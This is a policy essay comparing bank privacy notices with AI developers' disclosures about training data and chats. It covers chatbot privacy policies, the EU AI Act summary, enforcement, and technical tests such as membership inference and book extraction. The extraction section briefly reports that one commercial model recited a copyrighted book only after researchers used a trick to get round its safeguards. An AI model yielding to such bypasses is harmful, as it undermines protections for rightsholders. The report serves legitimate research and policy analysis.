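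Outsiders could challenge that sentence only if they could see the sources. They can test the K2 Team's reasons because the data and code are public, so anyone with enough computing power can train on a different mixture and see whether the scores fall. Outsiders can't run that test when a developer keeps its data secret, so requiring reasons without contents would give the public explanations it couldn't check.

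## Users' own conversations, where the bank notice fits best

Heron could not match an opt-out to Ana's forum comment. But if Ana opens a chatbot account and asks about tomato blight, the chatbot company has her email address and a record of everything she has asked. It can tell her what it does with her chats, offer her an opt-out, and apply her choice to her records alone. A bank is in the same position with its customers, so of all the material that developers train on, users' conversations suit the bank form best.

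Neither the EU template nor California's law makes a developer tell users whether they can refuse. Users have to find that out from privacy policies and help pages, which each company writes in its own words.

### Six companies' policies in 2025

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined what six US developers told the public about training on chats. By some estimates, the six have nearly 90 percent of the US chatbot market. The Stanford team started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened a new account with each chatbot to see which notices users see there. This gave them 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. They sorted the statements by hand into categories taken mostly from California's privacy law, and a second person reviewed each reader's work.

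The table shows their main results. It already reflects a change that Anthropic announced in August 2025, before the study came out.

| Company | Trains on chats by default? | Way to opt out? | Keeps chats indefinitely? | Accounts for ages 13 to 18? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
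| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

King and colleagues conclude that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. They inferred this for Amazon from a notice inside its Nova chatbot, because its written policies didn't mention AI training. They also read "may" as "yes" unless a company ruled the practice out. That rule is sensible for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it doesn't establish what each company does.

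The paper contradicts itself on two of these cells. The researchers write in the text that Google gave no clear route to opt out and that Amazon accepted users from the age of 13. These may be slips, but the researchers had to read 28 documents to fill in 30 cells, and some answers remained doubtful. A bank has to fill in its own table and is responsible for its accuracy.

Companies with other popular products had more to disclose. Microsoft trained on data from its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with its ads. Meta used posts, photos and captions from its social networks, but not private messages. A bank form would list this as sharing with affiliates, but that label fits badly when one company runs both the search engine and the chatbot, because the data never has to leave the company.

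The policies on children varied just as much. Microsoft did not train on chats from signed-in users under 18, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Meta, OpenAI and Amazon didn't address the question, and the researchers inferred that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats. Business customers got better terms, because companies typically left business data out of training by default.

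Google and OpenAI disclosed that people might read chats to improve the models. Google advised users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training.

### What has changed since

Anthropic used to train on chats only if users switched the setting on. In August 2025 it changed to training on them unless users opted out. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) told existing users that a pop-up window would ask for their choice. After 8 October they had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

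Bank customers can throw the notice away, but Claude users had to respond to that window to keep using the service. People can still click through a window without reading it, so the default matters. Anthropic's help pages describe training on chats that users "allow" it to use, while the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 describes training on chats "unless you opt out". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, shows the policy's sentence beside the earlier version. Both descriptions may be fair, since users see the choice either way, but only the policy's wording makes clear what happens if they leave the switch alone. Few bank customers used their opt-outs, so the default will probably determine whether most people's chats are used for training.

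OpenAI's default is the same as in 2025, but the company now has an advertising business. Under its *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, OpenAI personalizes ads for people on its Free and Go plans and may receive information from advertisers about those users' purchases. It also gives limited information to marketing partners so that it can advertise itself on other companies' sites. According to a machine-written log by ConductAtlas, the explicit permission for this sharing dates from about 1 May.

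The next table compares the two companies' rules for personal accounts. Most of the details come from their policies and from two help pages, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | The same, though new users see the choice when they sign up |
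| Chats it may still use after an opt-out | Those the user rates with a thumbs up or down | Those the user rates or reports, and those its safety systems flag |
| Normal retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | 30 days without training, up to five years with it |
| Longer retention | For banned accounts, fraud and legal duties | Two years for flagged chats, seven for their safety scores, five for rated chats |
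| Human review | Reviewers may read chats for training (2025 policies) | A few training staff may read chats, after the company separates them from the user's ID |
| Business accounts | No training unless the organization opts in | Separate commercial terms, which the 2025 change did not touch |
| Minimum age | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 | 18 |
| Corporate group | Affiliates may use the data as the policy allows | Affiliates and related companies may receive the data |
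| Ads in the chatbot | Yes, on the Free and Go plans | No |

Two companies' rules fit in one table, so a standard form for chats looks feasible. But those rules are spread over many pages, and a reader could easily miss the exceptions. For example, someone who switches off training and later presses the thumbs-down button on a bad answer may send the entire conversation to be used for training, and there may be no notice of this next to the switch.

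Terms have also changed for business customers that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. Since 9 June 2026, the company has kept their prompts and answers for 30 days if they use its most capable models, with exceptions for some organizations, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). Anthropic says it needs the records to detect misuse that shows up only across many requests. An affected customer that wants nothing kept has to use a less capable model.

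Policies also change far more often than the bank form does. ConductAtlas detected changes to OpenAI's policy on 1, 2 and 19 May and 12 June 2026, and another version took effect on 10 September. The newer wording adds that OpenAI collects Free and Go users' "ads history and interests". Frequent revision keeps a policy accurate, but a user who read it in April would have missed most of the year's changes on advertising.

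### A bank form for ChatGPT

The table below applies the bank form's three columns to a personal ChatGPT account in the United States, using OpenAI's May 2026 policy and its help page on training. The rows are illustrative, since no law defines them. "Unclear" means a careful reader can't determine the answer from those documents.

| Reason for using your data | Does OpenAI do this? | Can you limit it? |
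|---|---|---|
| To answer your questions and run your account | Yes | No |
| To check for fraud and misuse | Yes | No |
| To train OpenAI's models on your chats | Yes | Yes |
| To train on a chat that you have rated | Yes | Only by not rating it |
| To personalize the ads you see in ChatGPT | Yes, on Free and Go; **unclear** whether this uses the text of chats | Yes |
| To advertise OpenAI to you on other sites | Yes, with "limited information" | Yes, but **unclear** whether in every state |
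| For affiliates' own purposes | **Unclear** | **Unclear** |
| To share data with outsiders after removing what identifies you | Yes | **Unclear** |
| For outside companies to train their own models | **Unclear** | **Unclear** |
| To hand your data to a buyer if OpenAI is sold or goes bankrupt | Yes, it reserves the right | Only by deleting the data first |

OpenAI's answers are clearest on its own use of the data. It says it "may" train on chats, which is a "Yes" in the table, as it would be on the bank form. The training row is as clear as any on the bank form. It is also better for the customer than the bank's row on joint marketing, where the last column is usually "No", meaning customers can't limit the sharing.

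Most of the unclear cells concern other companies. Affiliates may use personal data "in a manner consistent with this policy", which could mean anything from processing payments to marketing their own products. The bank form lists those two uses separately. OpenAI also shares de-identified data with third parties, for purposes that include improving its services. The policy leaves unclear whether another developer could train on that data, or whether switching off training keeps a user's chats out of the shared data.

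OpenAI could fill in all of these cells quickly because the answers depend on its own contracts and intentions. Missing records and untraceable sources are sometimes valid reasons for not answering about web data, but they don't apply here. If regulators required a form like this, companies would have to choose "Yes" or "No" in each row, and some would probably discover that they had never decided on an answer.

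The answers would also help people choose a chatbot. Anthropic would give the same answer as OpenAI on training, but would answer "No" on ads in the chatbot.

A company whose practices differ between account types would need more than one form, like a bank whose practices differ between products. The form for ChatGPT's business plans would have a "No" in the training row, and an employee who also has a personal account would need to know which account they are using.

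### What the switch cannot reach

Suppose Ana uses Claude from January and switches off training in June. Anthropic promises in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* to stop using her stored chats in future training runs. Her chats stay in any run that has already started and in models already trained. If a run began in March and finishes in the autumn, the resulting model will still have been trained on her winter chats.

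OpenAI promises less about past conversations. Once a user opts out, it won't train on new conversations, but its help page doesn't mention older ones. Deleting those may not keep them out of training either. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but not if it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account for training.

Opting out affects only future use, so a bank customer who opts out today can't recall a list that the bank sold last year. But a chatbot company could easily adopt the 30-day wait that protects a bank's new customers, and keep a new user's chats out of training for the first month. The delay matters more for a chatbot than for a bank, because a firm that bought a list can delete it, while King and colleagues note that it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of one piece of training data on a model.

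Removing names makes this harder. In *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic explains that it separates chats from the user's ID before using them. This protects Ana if someone on the training staff reads her chats. But a company that has thoroughly cut the link can no longer find her chats when she changes her mind, as OpenAI acknowledges in its exception for deleted chats. Anthropic's promise to stop using her stored chats implies that some link remains until training begins, though its help pages don't explain how it works. Banks avoid this conflict because they keep customers' names on their records.

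A company may also be unable to keep its own promises about deletion. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep consumers' ChatGPT content, contrary to its normal practice. OpenAI fought the order, but users who had read its policy and deleted their chats had no say.

The account holder controls the switch, but conversations often include information about other people. If Ana asks how to help her sister through a divorce, her sister's troubles may end up in the training data. The sister has no account, will get no notice, and may never learn of the chat. Anthropic's July policy makes users responsible for having the right to enter what they enter, which leaves the sister's privacy up to Ana. OpenAI lets users upload their phone's address book, including the details of contacts who don't use its services. Banks also hold information about outsiders,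 such as the people their customers pay, but a chat can include much more sensitive details than the name and amount in a payment record, such as a diagnosis.

Users also reveal a great deal about themselves. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* recommends caution with health records, passwords and bank details. That advice is sound, but someone asking for help with a medical letter or a debt can hardly leave the details out. A bank can list the kinds of information it collects on a form, but a chatbot company can't do the same because it collects whatever users type.

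Ana is a customer, but she also wrote a forum comment. Switching off training in her account has no effect on that comment, which may reach the same model through a web crawl. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for people who aren't users. They can object to its use of their personal data or ask it to delete the data, but the company warns that these rights are limited and that handling requests about training data is complex. Each person has to write to the company, which then has to find their data. A column headed "Can you limit this?" couldn't offer people whose writing was scraped the same choice as customers, because the company has no account in which to record their answer.

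### When the company changes hands

A notice describes what one company does, and that company may go out of business. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its users' chats up for sale. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that two days after the filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court it had to address children's safety and users' privacy before any sale. In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the terms of the auction.

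*Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to minors. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists, and the sale included risk scores for users the company had flagged as at risk. The only bidder Character.AI had disclosed was founded on 13 November, one day before the company chose it as the lead bidder. A bankruptcy judge approved that choice on 24 November, and the auction was set for 1 December. The states complained that nothing in the deal would require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data.

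They also quoted that policy, in which the company told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Under US bankruptcy law, a company whose policy forbids passing personal information to outsiders can sell it only in a way that fits the policy, or after a court has heard from an independent privacy ombudsman and approved the sale. So a user who relied on the promise has some protection from the bankruptcy court, but not from the switch in the account.

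A company can avoid the problem by promising less. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to transfer personal data in a merger or bankruptcy. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) states, "We don't sell your data", while the policy itself provides that Anthropic will disclose users' data as part of a merger, bankruptcy or similar transaction. The two statements are consistent because "selling data" has a narrow legal meaning, but few users are likely to understand it that way. The "No" that banks write in the nonaffiliates row misleads in much the same way.

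GLBA would not have given bank customers a veto either, because it lets a bank disclose their records for a proposed or actual sale or merger without offering an opt-out, as long as the records concern only customers of the business for sale. On the bank form, these disclosures fall under "everyday business purposes", but the standard text there doesn't mention them, so even a customer who read the form closely would not learn about them.

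The rules that protect bank customers bind whoever receives their records. Under Regulation P, a bidder that sees the records during negotiations may use them only to evaluate the deal, so a losing bidder can't keep them as a mailing list. A bank that takes over the accounts must send customers its own privacy notice within a reasonable time and again offer them whatever opt-outs the law requires. It may share more than the old bank did, but it must still meet the legal minimum for protecting customers. Regulators also review bank mergers before they go ahead.

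King and colleagues note that the United States has no general federal privacy law, so the buyer of a chatbot company may face only a patchwork of state rules. The attorneys general were in effect asking the court to impose on one sale the conditions that Regulation P applies to every buyer of a bank.

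## Who checks the answers

Regulation P can bind the buyer of a bank because examiners may inspect the buyer's files to see whether it complied. No comparable examiner checks an AI developer's summary of its training data. Europe's regulator can demand documents but has ruled out the most direct check, and California has a law but no inspector to check compliance.

### Inside the bank

Five federal agencies examine banks and credit unions for compliance with GLBA. GAO describes how they do it. Before a visit, examiners ask the bank for its internal policies, its data-sharing agreements with affiliates, its contracts with outside companies and its log of complaints. They also read internal audit reports and notes of board meetings. If something looks weak, they use a set of privacy procedures to compare the bank's notice with its practices. The last step is transaction testing, in which examiners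 look at individual records.

All five agencies told GAO that between 2014 and 2018 their examiners did not routinely test financial privacy, because they had found no elevated risk at most institutions. Smaller banks generally don't share data in ways that give customers the right to opt out, so there was less to test.

The violations that regulators found were mostly minor. Over the five years, they found 248 institutions in breach of Regulation P, out of more than 10,000 banks and credit unions. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation found 141 of them, the credit union regulator 70, the Federal Reserve 19, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency 17 and the CFPB one. Some cases ended in informal measures, such as a written commitment to fix the problem.

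GAO read 23 of the examinations that had found violations. One bank had a broken link to its privacy notice. One credit union told members that it shared data with affiliates, although it had no affiliates. Others were more serious:

- Some customers who had opted out stayed in an outside company's marketing programs.
- A credit union sold members' information to an insurance company for joint marketing without adequate notice or an opt-out.
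- A bank lost track of a joint marketing agreement, and the lapse contributed to a release of customers' account numbers, the kind of data MemberWorks had exploited, to the other company.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the 248, because four of the five agencies could not search their databases for the examinations that had covered privacy. The agencies' reasoning was also partly circular, because they looked harder where customers complained. A customer whose name stays on a marketing list after opting out is unlikely to notice. This helps explain how a university team with a search program could find two dozen banks that wrongly told customers they could not opt out.

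Still, the examiners found things no outsider could have, such as the opted-out customers who stayed on the list. Outsiders can watch a bank's website, as Xian and colleagues did when they counted advertisers' cookies, but they can't read its contracts. The threat of a visit may matter more than the visits themselves, since a bank filling in its form knows an examiner could ask for the agreement behind each "No".

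### What the AI Office may demand

The European Commission's AI Office can formally request documents and information from a developer under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model. It can also require changes, restrict a model's availability and impose fines.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine may reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 15 million limit is higher for turnovers below 500 million euros, so a start-up with sales of 20 million could in theory owe most of a year's sales. A company with sales of 100 billion could owe 3 billion. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A developer also risks a fine if it gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, so repeating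 a false public answer to the AI Office is a second offense.

These powers are less useful for checking a training-data summary than a bank examiner's are for checking a privacy notice, although they look stronger. The AI Office can evaluate a model by running it and measuring its behavior, but this reveals little about the sources of its training data. To check those, the Office would need the developer's files. Under *Recital 108*, an introductory passage of the Act, the Office should monitor whether developers have published a summary, but it should not carry out a "work-by-work assessment of the training data in terms of copyright compliance".

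The European Commission's explanatory notice also rules out checking whether a developer used specific content, regardless of whether the use was lawful. That would exclude the AI counterpart of a transaction test, in which a bank examiner picks a customer who opted out and checks whether her records went to a marketer anyway. For Heron AI, the fictional developer, the test would mean picking a website that had opted out of crawling and checking whether its pages were in the training files.

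The restriction is easy to defend on practical grounds, since a small office can't judge the copyright status of billions of pages. But checking a sample of a few hundred websites would take little work and no judgment about copyright. The AI Office can also still make checks that need no sampling. If a summary has no list of domain names, the office could demand one without opening a file. It could then ask for the developer's own count of words per domain and compare it with the published list.

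### The first requests

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, asking more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said these companies had not published the training-data form or had not answered earlier, informal questions about copyright. Other requests, to some makers of the most advanced models, concerned model theft and access for outside testers.

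The Commission did not name the companies. If Virkkunen's description is complete, a developer that had published a vague summary and replied politely to informal questions would not have received a letter about copyright. Starting with developers that stay silent is sensible, but it puts no pressure on those that give bad answers. This approach may also explain why so many summaries appeared in the weeks around the deadline while almost none contained a list of websites.

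Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, calls the supervision before August "very cooperative". He reports that the Commission's requests were less simple than their heading, "Simple request for information", suggested. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine for silence only after that. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes that a request for information is not a finding against anyone.

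No finding or fine over a training-data summary had become public by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was by then asking OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, such as those about computing power and test results. Their examples do not include training data, but the point applies there at least as well.

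The AI Office has opened new channels for whistleblowers and complaints. The whistleblower channel could help more than the formal powers. Outside readers couldn't tell a false "No" in the box about user data from a true one, and the people most likely to know the difference work for the developer.

The European Commission has hinted that relying on developers to answer rightsholders' requests voluntarily may not be enough. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), it promised to assess whether summaries conform to the template and to explore "complementary mechanisms" that would help rightsholders get the information they need, but it did not describe any such mechanisms.

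### A publisher without proof

A Hungarian publisher's case against Google shows what can happen when this information is missing. Like Company sued over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles, and a Hungarian court sent questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* calls it the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach that court.

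*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (3 November 2026) advised the court to treat the questions about training as hypothetical and inadmissible, partly because "nothing supports the assumption" that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. Szpunar did analyze the chatbot's use of the articles to answer users' questions. He accepted that this had presumably happened, because such use leaves traces in the answers. The opinion does not bind the court, which has not yet ruled.

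A list of crawled domains might have given the publisher some support, if its sites were large enough to be included. Google did not yet have to publish one for the models in the dispute, because they came out before August 2025. The Commission's notice refers rightsholders to Article 8 of an EU directive on enforcing intellectual property, which lets a court order a party to reveal where infringing material came from. But a claimant can use Article 8 only during a court case, and needs some evidence to start one.

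### California's law without an inspector

AB 2013 doesn't include an enforcement clause or a penalty. Lawyers expect the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other law as an unfair business practice. The attorney general and local prosecutors can sue under that law for penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, and they can win only what they lost or an order to stop the violation. A novelist who finds a developer's notice uninformative probably hasn't lost money or property because of it, and so couldn't sue.

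It is unclear whether a missing notice would count as one violation or as one for every Californian who used the system. The penalty would matter to a large company only if violations were counted per user. The state does not appear to have brought a case against any developer so far. In the best-known lawsuit, xAI sued the attorney general before the law took effect.

### Asking the model: membership inference

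An outsider without access to a developer's files can still test the finished model. Membership inference is a family of statistical tests for estimating whether a particular text was in the training data.

The simplest test of whether a text was in a model's training data uses next-word prediction. Training raises the probability that a model gives to each word of its training texts, so those words should get a slightly higher average probability than the words of similar texts it wasn't trained on. The tester measures this average and sets a cut-off. But any model will give a high probability to bland or much-quoted text, even if the text wasn't in its training data. Better tests therefore train many small reference models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the target model resembles.

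Researchers score such tests by AUC, the chance that a test ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen outside text. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several tests on models whose training data is public and found most of them barely better than guessing, as reported in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used the compute-heavy version with reference models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. It beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions.

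Suppose an authors' society tests 1,000 books, 100 of which a developer used. A test with an AUC of 0.7 might catch 20 percent of the used books and wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest, in which case 45 of the 65 flagged books would be ones the developer hadn't used.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training (100) | 20 | 80 |
| Not used (900) | 45 | 855 |

Most of the 65 flagged books are false alarms. An author whose book wasn't flagged has learned even less, because the test lowered the chance that the developer had used her book from 10 percent to only about 8.6 percent.

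Puerto and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that the tests can work when the tester has many documents from the same source and combines the weak evidence from each. This approach suits a newspaper with an archive better than a novelist with one book.

Zhang, Das and colleagues raise a deeper objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). To claim that a test gives false alarms only 5 percent of the time, a tester has to know how the same model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the text. Only the developer could build that version of the model. An outsider has to guess by comparing the text with others that seem similar, and the developer can always argue that they are not similar enough.

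### Getting a model to recite

A model that can reproduce a long passage word for word was almost certainly trained on a copy of it. A researcher can test for this by giving the model the opening of a passage and checking whether it continues with the original text.

In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested how much of various books the models had memorized. Because the models can be downloaded, they could read the probabilities directly without generating any text. They cut each book into overlapping passages and calculated how likely a model was, given the start of each passage, to produce the next 50 tokens exactly. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the probability was above one half for 42 percent of the first *Harry Potter* book. Reaching one half over 50 tokens requires an average probability of about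 98.6 percent for each correct token, so chance can't explain the result. Most other books they tested showed far less memorization.

Commercial models are harder to test because developers filter their answers and train them to refuse some requests. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang (2026) asked four commercial models to continue the same book. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 77 percent of it nearly word for word and Grok 3 produced 70 percent, both without any trick to get round their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost 96 percent, but only after such a trick. GPT-4.1 resisted much longer, then refused to go on after 4 percent.

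The last figure comes from a test that a refusal cut short, so it does not show that OpenAI used less of the book than its rivals. A model may also have learned a book it cannot recite, as happens with most books. Even when a model does recite a book, extraction does not identify the source, which could be a bought copy, a pirate library or thousands of quotations on fan sites. The summary's categories depend on that source.

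### Planted text

A website owner can prepare a test before any crawler visits her site. She invents, say, 1,000 nonsense sentences, hides one chosen at random on her page and keeps the other 999 private. Later she ranks all 1,000 by how familiar they are to the model. If the model was not trained on her page, the published sentence has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of design because the random choice makes the false-alarm rate known, unlike in ordinary membership inference.

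It is hard to make one sentence among trillions of words leave a detectable trace in a model. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted sentences they called traps in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. For traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC was about 0.75. Ordinary tests had found no trace of the books in the same model, so the traps helped. But a developer's duplicate filter removes sentences repeated that often, and a developer who deleted the trap and trained on the rest of the page would pass the test.

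Planted text works much better when a chatbot looks things up while it answers. In a lawsuit filed in October 2025, Reddit alleges that it created a post only Google's search crawler could reach, and that the post's contents appeared in answers from the AI search company Perplexity within hours. The compulsory part of the EU summary doesn't cover this kind of use.

### Proofs of training

Cryptography offers a different kind of check, in which the developer cooperates but does not have to reveal its data, even to a regulator. Before training, the developer publishes a short fingerprint of the whole dataset, which would change if any file changed. During training, it records how the model's parameters change at each step. It then produces a mathematical proof that these steps, applied to the data with that fingerprint, lead to the finished model. The regulator can verify this proof.

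The obstacle is the computation needed to produce a proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters, though the proof takes only a fraction of a second to check. SmolLM3, one of the smallest models with an EU summary, has 300 times as many parameters, and training a language model takes a great many steps.

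A cheaper method gives up some secrecy, because the inspector must see some of the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer save copies of the model at intervals and hand over its records. The inspector can then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check whether the results match, though this still takes considerable computing power. Bank examiners do something similar when they test a sample of transactions.

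Proofs of this kind come closest to showing that a developer did not use something. A developer with a fixed and complete list of its files can prove that a given file isn't on it. The proof covers only that exact file, so it would not rule out a reformatted copy or another model's paraphrase. It also can't be made afterwards, because the developer has to commit to its data before training starts. No published EU summary includes such a proof, and the template doesn't call for one.

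### What a lawsuit can open

The most detailed facts about training data have come from US courts. In a civil case there, each side can use a process called discovery to demand the other's internal documents, question its employees under oath and inspect its data.

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. Ten months later, Judge William Alsup described in his ruling what discovery had revealed. In early 2021, an Anthropic founder had downloaded Books3, the pirated collection that circulated under a false license. That June, Anthropic downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate library LibGen, and in July 2022 at least two million from another, Pirate Library Mirror. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

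The $1.5 billion settlement that followed covers about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 for each before legal fees. It covers far fewer works than the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded because many copies were duplicates and many books lacked the required US copyright registration. Authors could search the list of covered works for their books, which they can't do with any large developer's training-data summary. Anthropic downloaded the listed books but did not necessarily train on all of them.

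Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions printed texts that the company acquired. That is consistent with the scanning that Judge Alsup described, but nobody could have worked out the scale of the scanning from the summary. The summary covers a later model and need not mention the pirated files if Anthropic did not train that model on them.

Discovery is slow and expensive, and much of what it uncovers stays confidential. The New York Times and other newspapers suing OpenAI told the court in November 2024 that their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours that month searching OpenAI's training data, in a controlled setting that the company provided. Then OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the search results. The episode is also evidence that a work-by-work search is technically possible, since OpenAI had the files and the newspapers could look for their articles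 in them.

Few rightsholders can pay for discovery, and European claimants have much weaker tools for obtaining an opponent's documents. Discovery also requires someone to suspect enough to sue, so it corrects the answers of only the most conspicuous companies.

### How unchecked labels drift

Privacy labels in app stores are an example of a fixed form that almost nobody checks. Apple has required them since December 2020, and Google followed in 2022. Developers answer standard questions about what data their apps collect, and the stores publish the answers largely on trust.

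For *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (2022), Koch, Wessels and colleagues installed 1,687 iPhone apps, opened each one without touching anything else, and recorded what it sent over the network. At least 276, or 16 percent, transmitted data that their labels did not declare. The true share is probably higher, since most apps collect more once a person starts using them.

*See No Evil* (Mozilla, 2023) compared labels with privacy policies for 40 popular apps in Google's store and found some discrepancy in nearly 80 percent. Like the bank study of 2025, it checked a company's statements only against each other, so it does not show which one was wrong.

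Dishonesty explains only some of the inaccurate labels. Li, Reiman, Cranor and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iPhone developers fill in privacy labels for their own apps (*Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Labels*). The developers sometimes left out data they collected and sometimes declared data they didn't. They misread Apple's definitions, and some didn't know what data the third-party code in their apps was sending. An AI developer that relies on other people's datasets is in a similar position.

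Labels also go out of date. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (Balash, Ali and colleagues, 2022) took almost weekly snapshots of more than 1.6 million apps for over a year and found that developers rarely changed a label once they had created it. Apps change constantly, so some of those labels must have become wrong without anyone making a false statement. The EU's six-monthly updates could lapse in the same way, because an outsider can't tell whether a summary is unchanged because the data is the same or because nobody updated it.

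Researchers were able to find the errors in app labels because an app sends data across a network that the phone's owner controls, where anyone with the right software can watch. Outsiders can observe much less of training. A site owner's server log may show that GPTBot copied 400 pages on a certain day, but not whether OpenAI kept them. A wrong answer in a training-data summary is therefore likely to last longer than one in an app store. The 16 percent error rate among apps, where mistakes are comparatively easy to catch, is no reason for confidence in the summaries.

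## What a fixed form for training data would need

Most proposals for better training-data summaries would change the questions developers answer or where they publish the answers. Few deal with false answers. The pressure for change is strongest in Europe, where the European Commission describes its own template as a "common minimal baseline". The Commission collected opinions on copyright and AI from 29 September to 3 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Two weeks after the consultation closed, Germany and ten other EU countries called for new copyright rules, as Euronews' *Time for action* (2026) reports.

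### One register and one format

Blankvoort and colleagues recommend that the AI Office host every summary on a central website, where developers would also fill in the form, so that readers would no longer have to search for summaries. The site could also show which summaries were missing, but only if the AI Office listed the models that need one. Researchers could count the banks without a readable form in 2013 because a federal agency keeps a directory of banks. The nearest equivalent for AI is the AI Accountability Lab's list, which depends on one research group continuing the work.

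Online forms can also reject bad answers. The graders found that answers in the template's open text boxes varied so much that comparing them was laborious, and they want more questions with a fixed type of answer. Software could refuse a summary that leaves the domain list empty or, like OpenAI's, adds a third box to a yes-or-no question. It couldn't detect a source that the developer left out.

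Blankvoort and colleagues would also add a version number and a link to earlier versions, so that readers could see what had changed. Another new field would show whether the model is a modified version of an older one. If so, the developer would link to the older model's summary or explain why there isn't one. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 doesn't describe the earlier model it was built on, and the graders couldn't tell whether the rules required that.

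A strict rule requiring one summary per model would have stopped Google from covering eight models in one document, but it wouldn't stop a developer from pasting the same vague text into eight documents.

### Names, versions and proportions

The most detailed alternative to the EU template predates it. In *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content*, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) set out what they thought the AI Act required. Gahntz, of the Mozilla Foundation, later helped write the study that graded the published summaries.

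| Subject | EU template | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Three bands for each kind | Total number of works and tokens, and how the developer counts tokens |
| Datasets | Names of large public ones | Names of all datasets, with each one's share of the total |
| Crawled websites | Top 10 percent of domains | Top 5 percent or 100,000 domains for each kind of data, with weights |
| Licensed material | Yes or no, and the kinds of data | Source, license, and whether the deal is exclusive |
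| Dates | Latest collection date, and the crawling period | Date range for every source, including synthetic data |
| Selection | Not required | Rules for including and removing material, and the reasons for them |

With exact names and dates, a novelist would know which Common Crawl snapshot to search, and with proportions, a business could tell what a model mostly learned from. The blueprint is less convincing on domains. It would require a smaller share of domain names than the official rule, and it doesn't specify whether 5 percent or 100,000 applies when the two differ. Its separate list for each kind of data would at least end the confusion about how to rank a video site against a newspaper.

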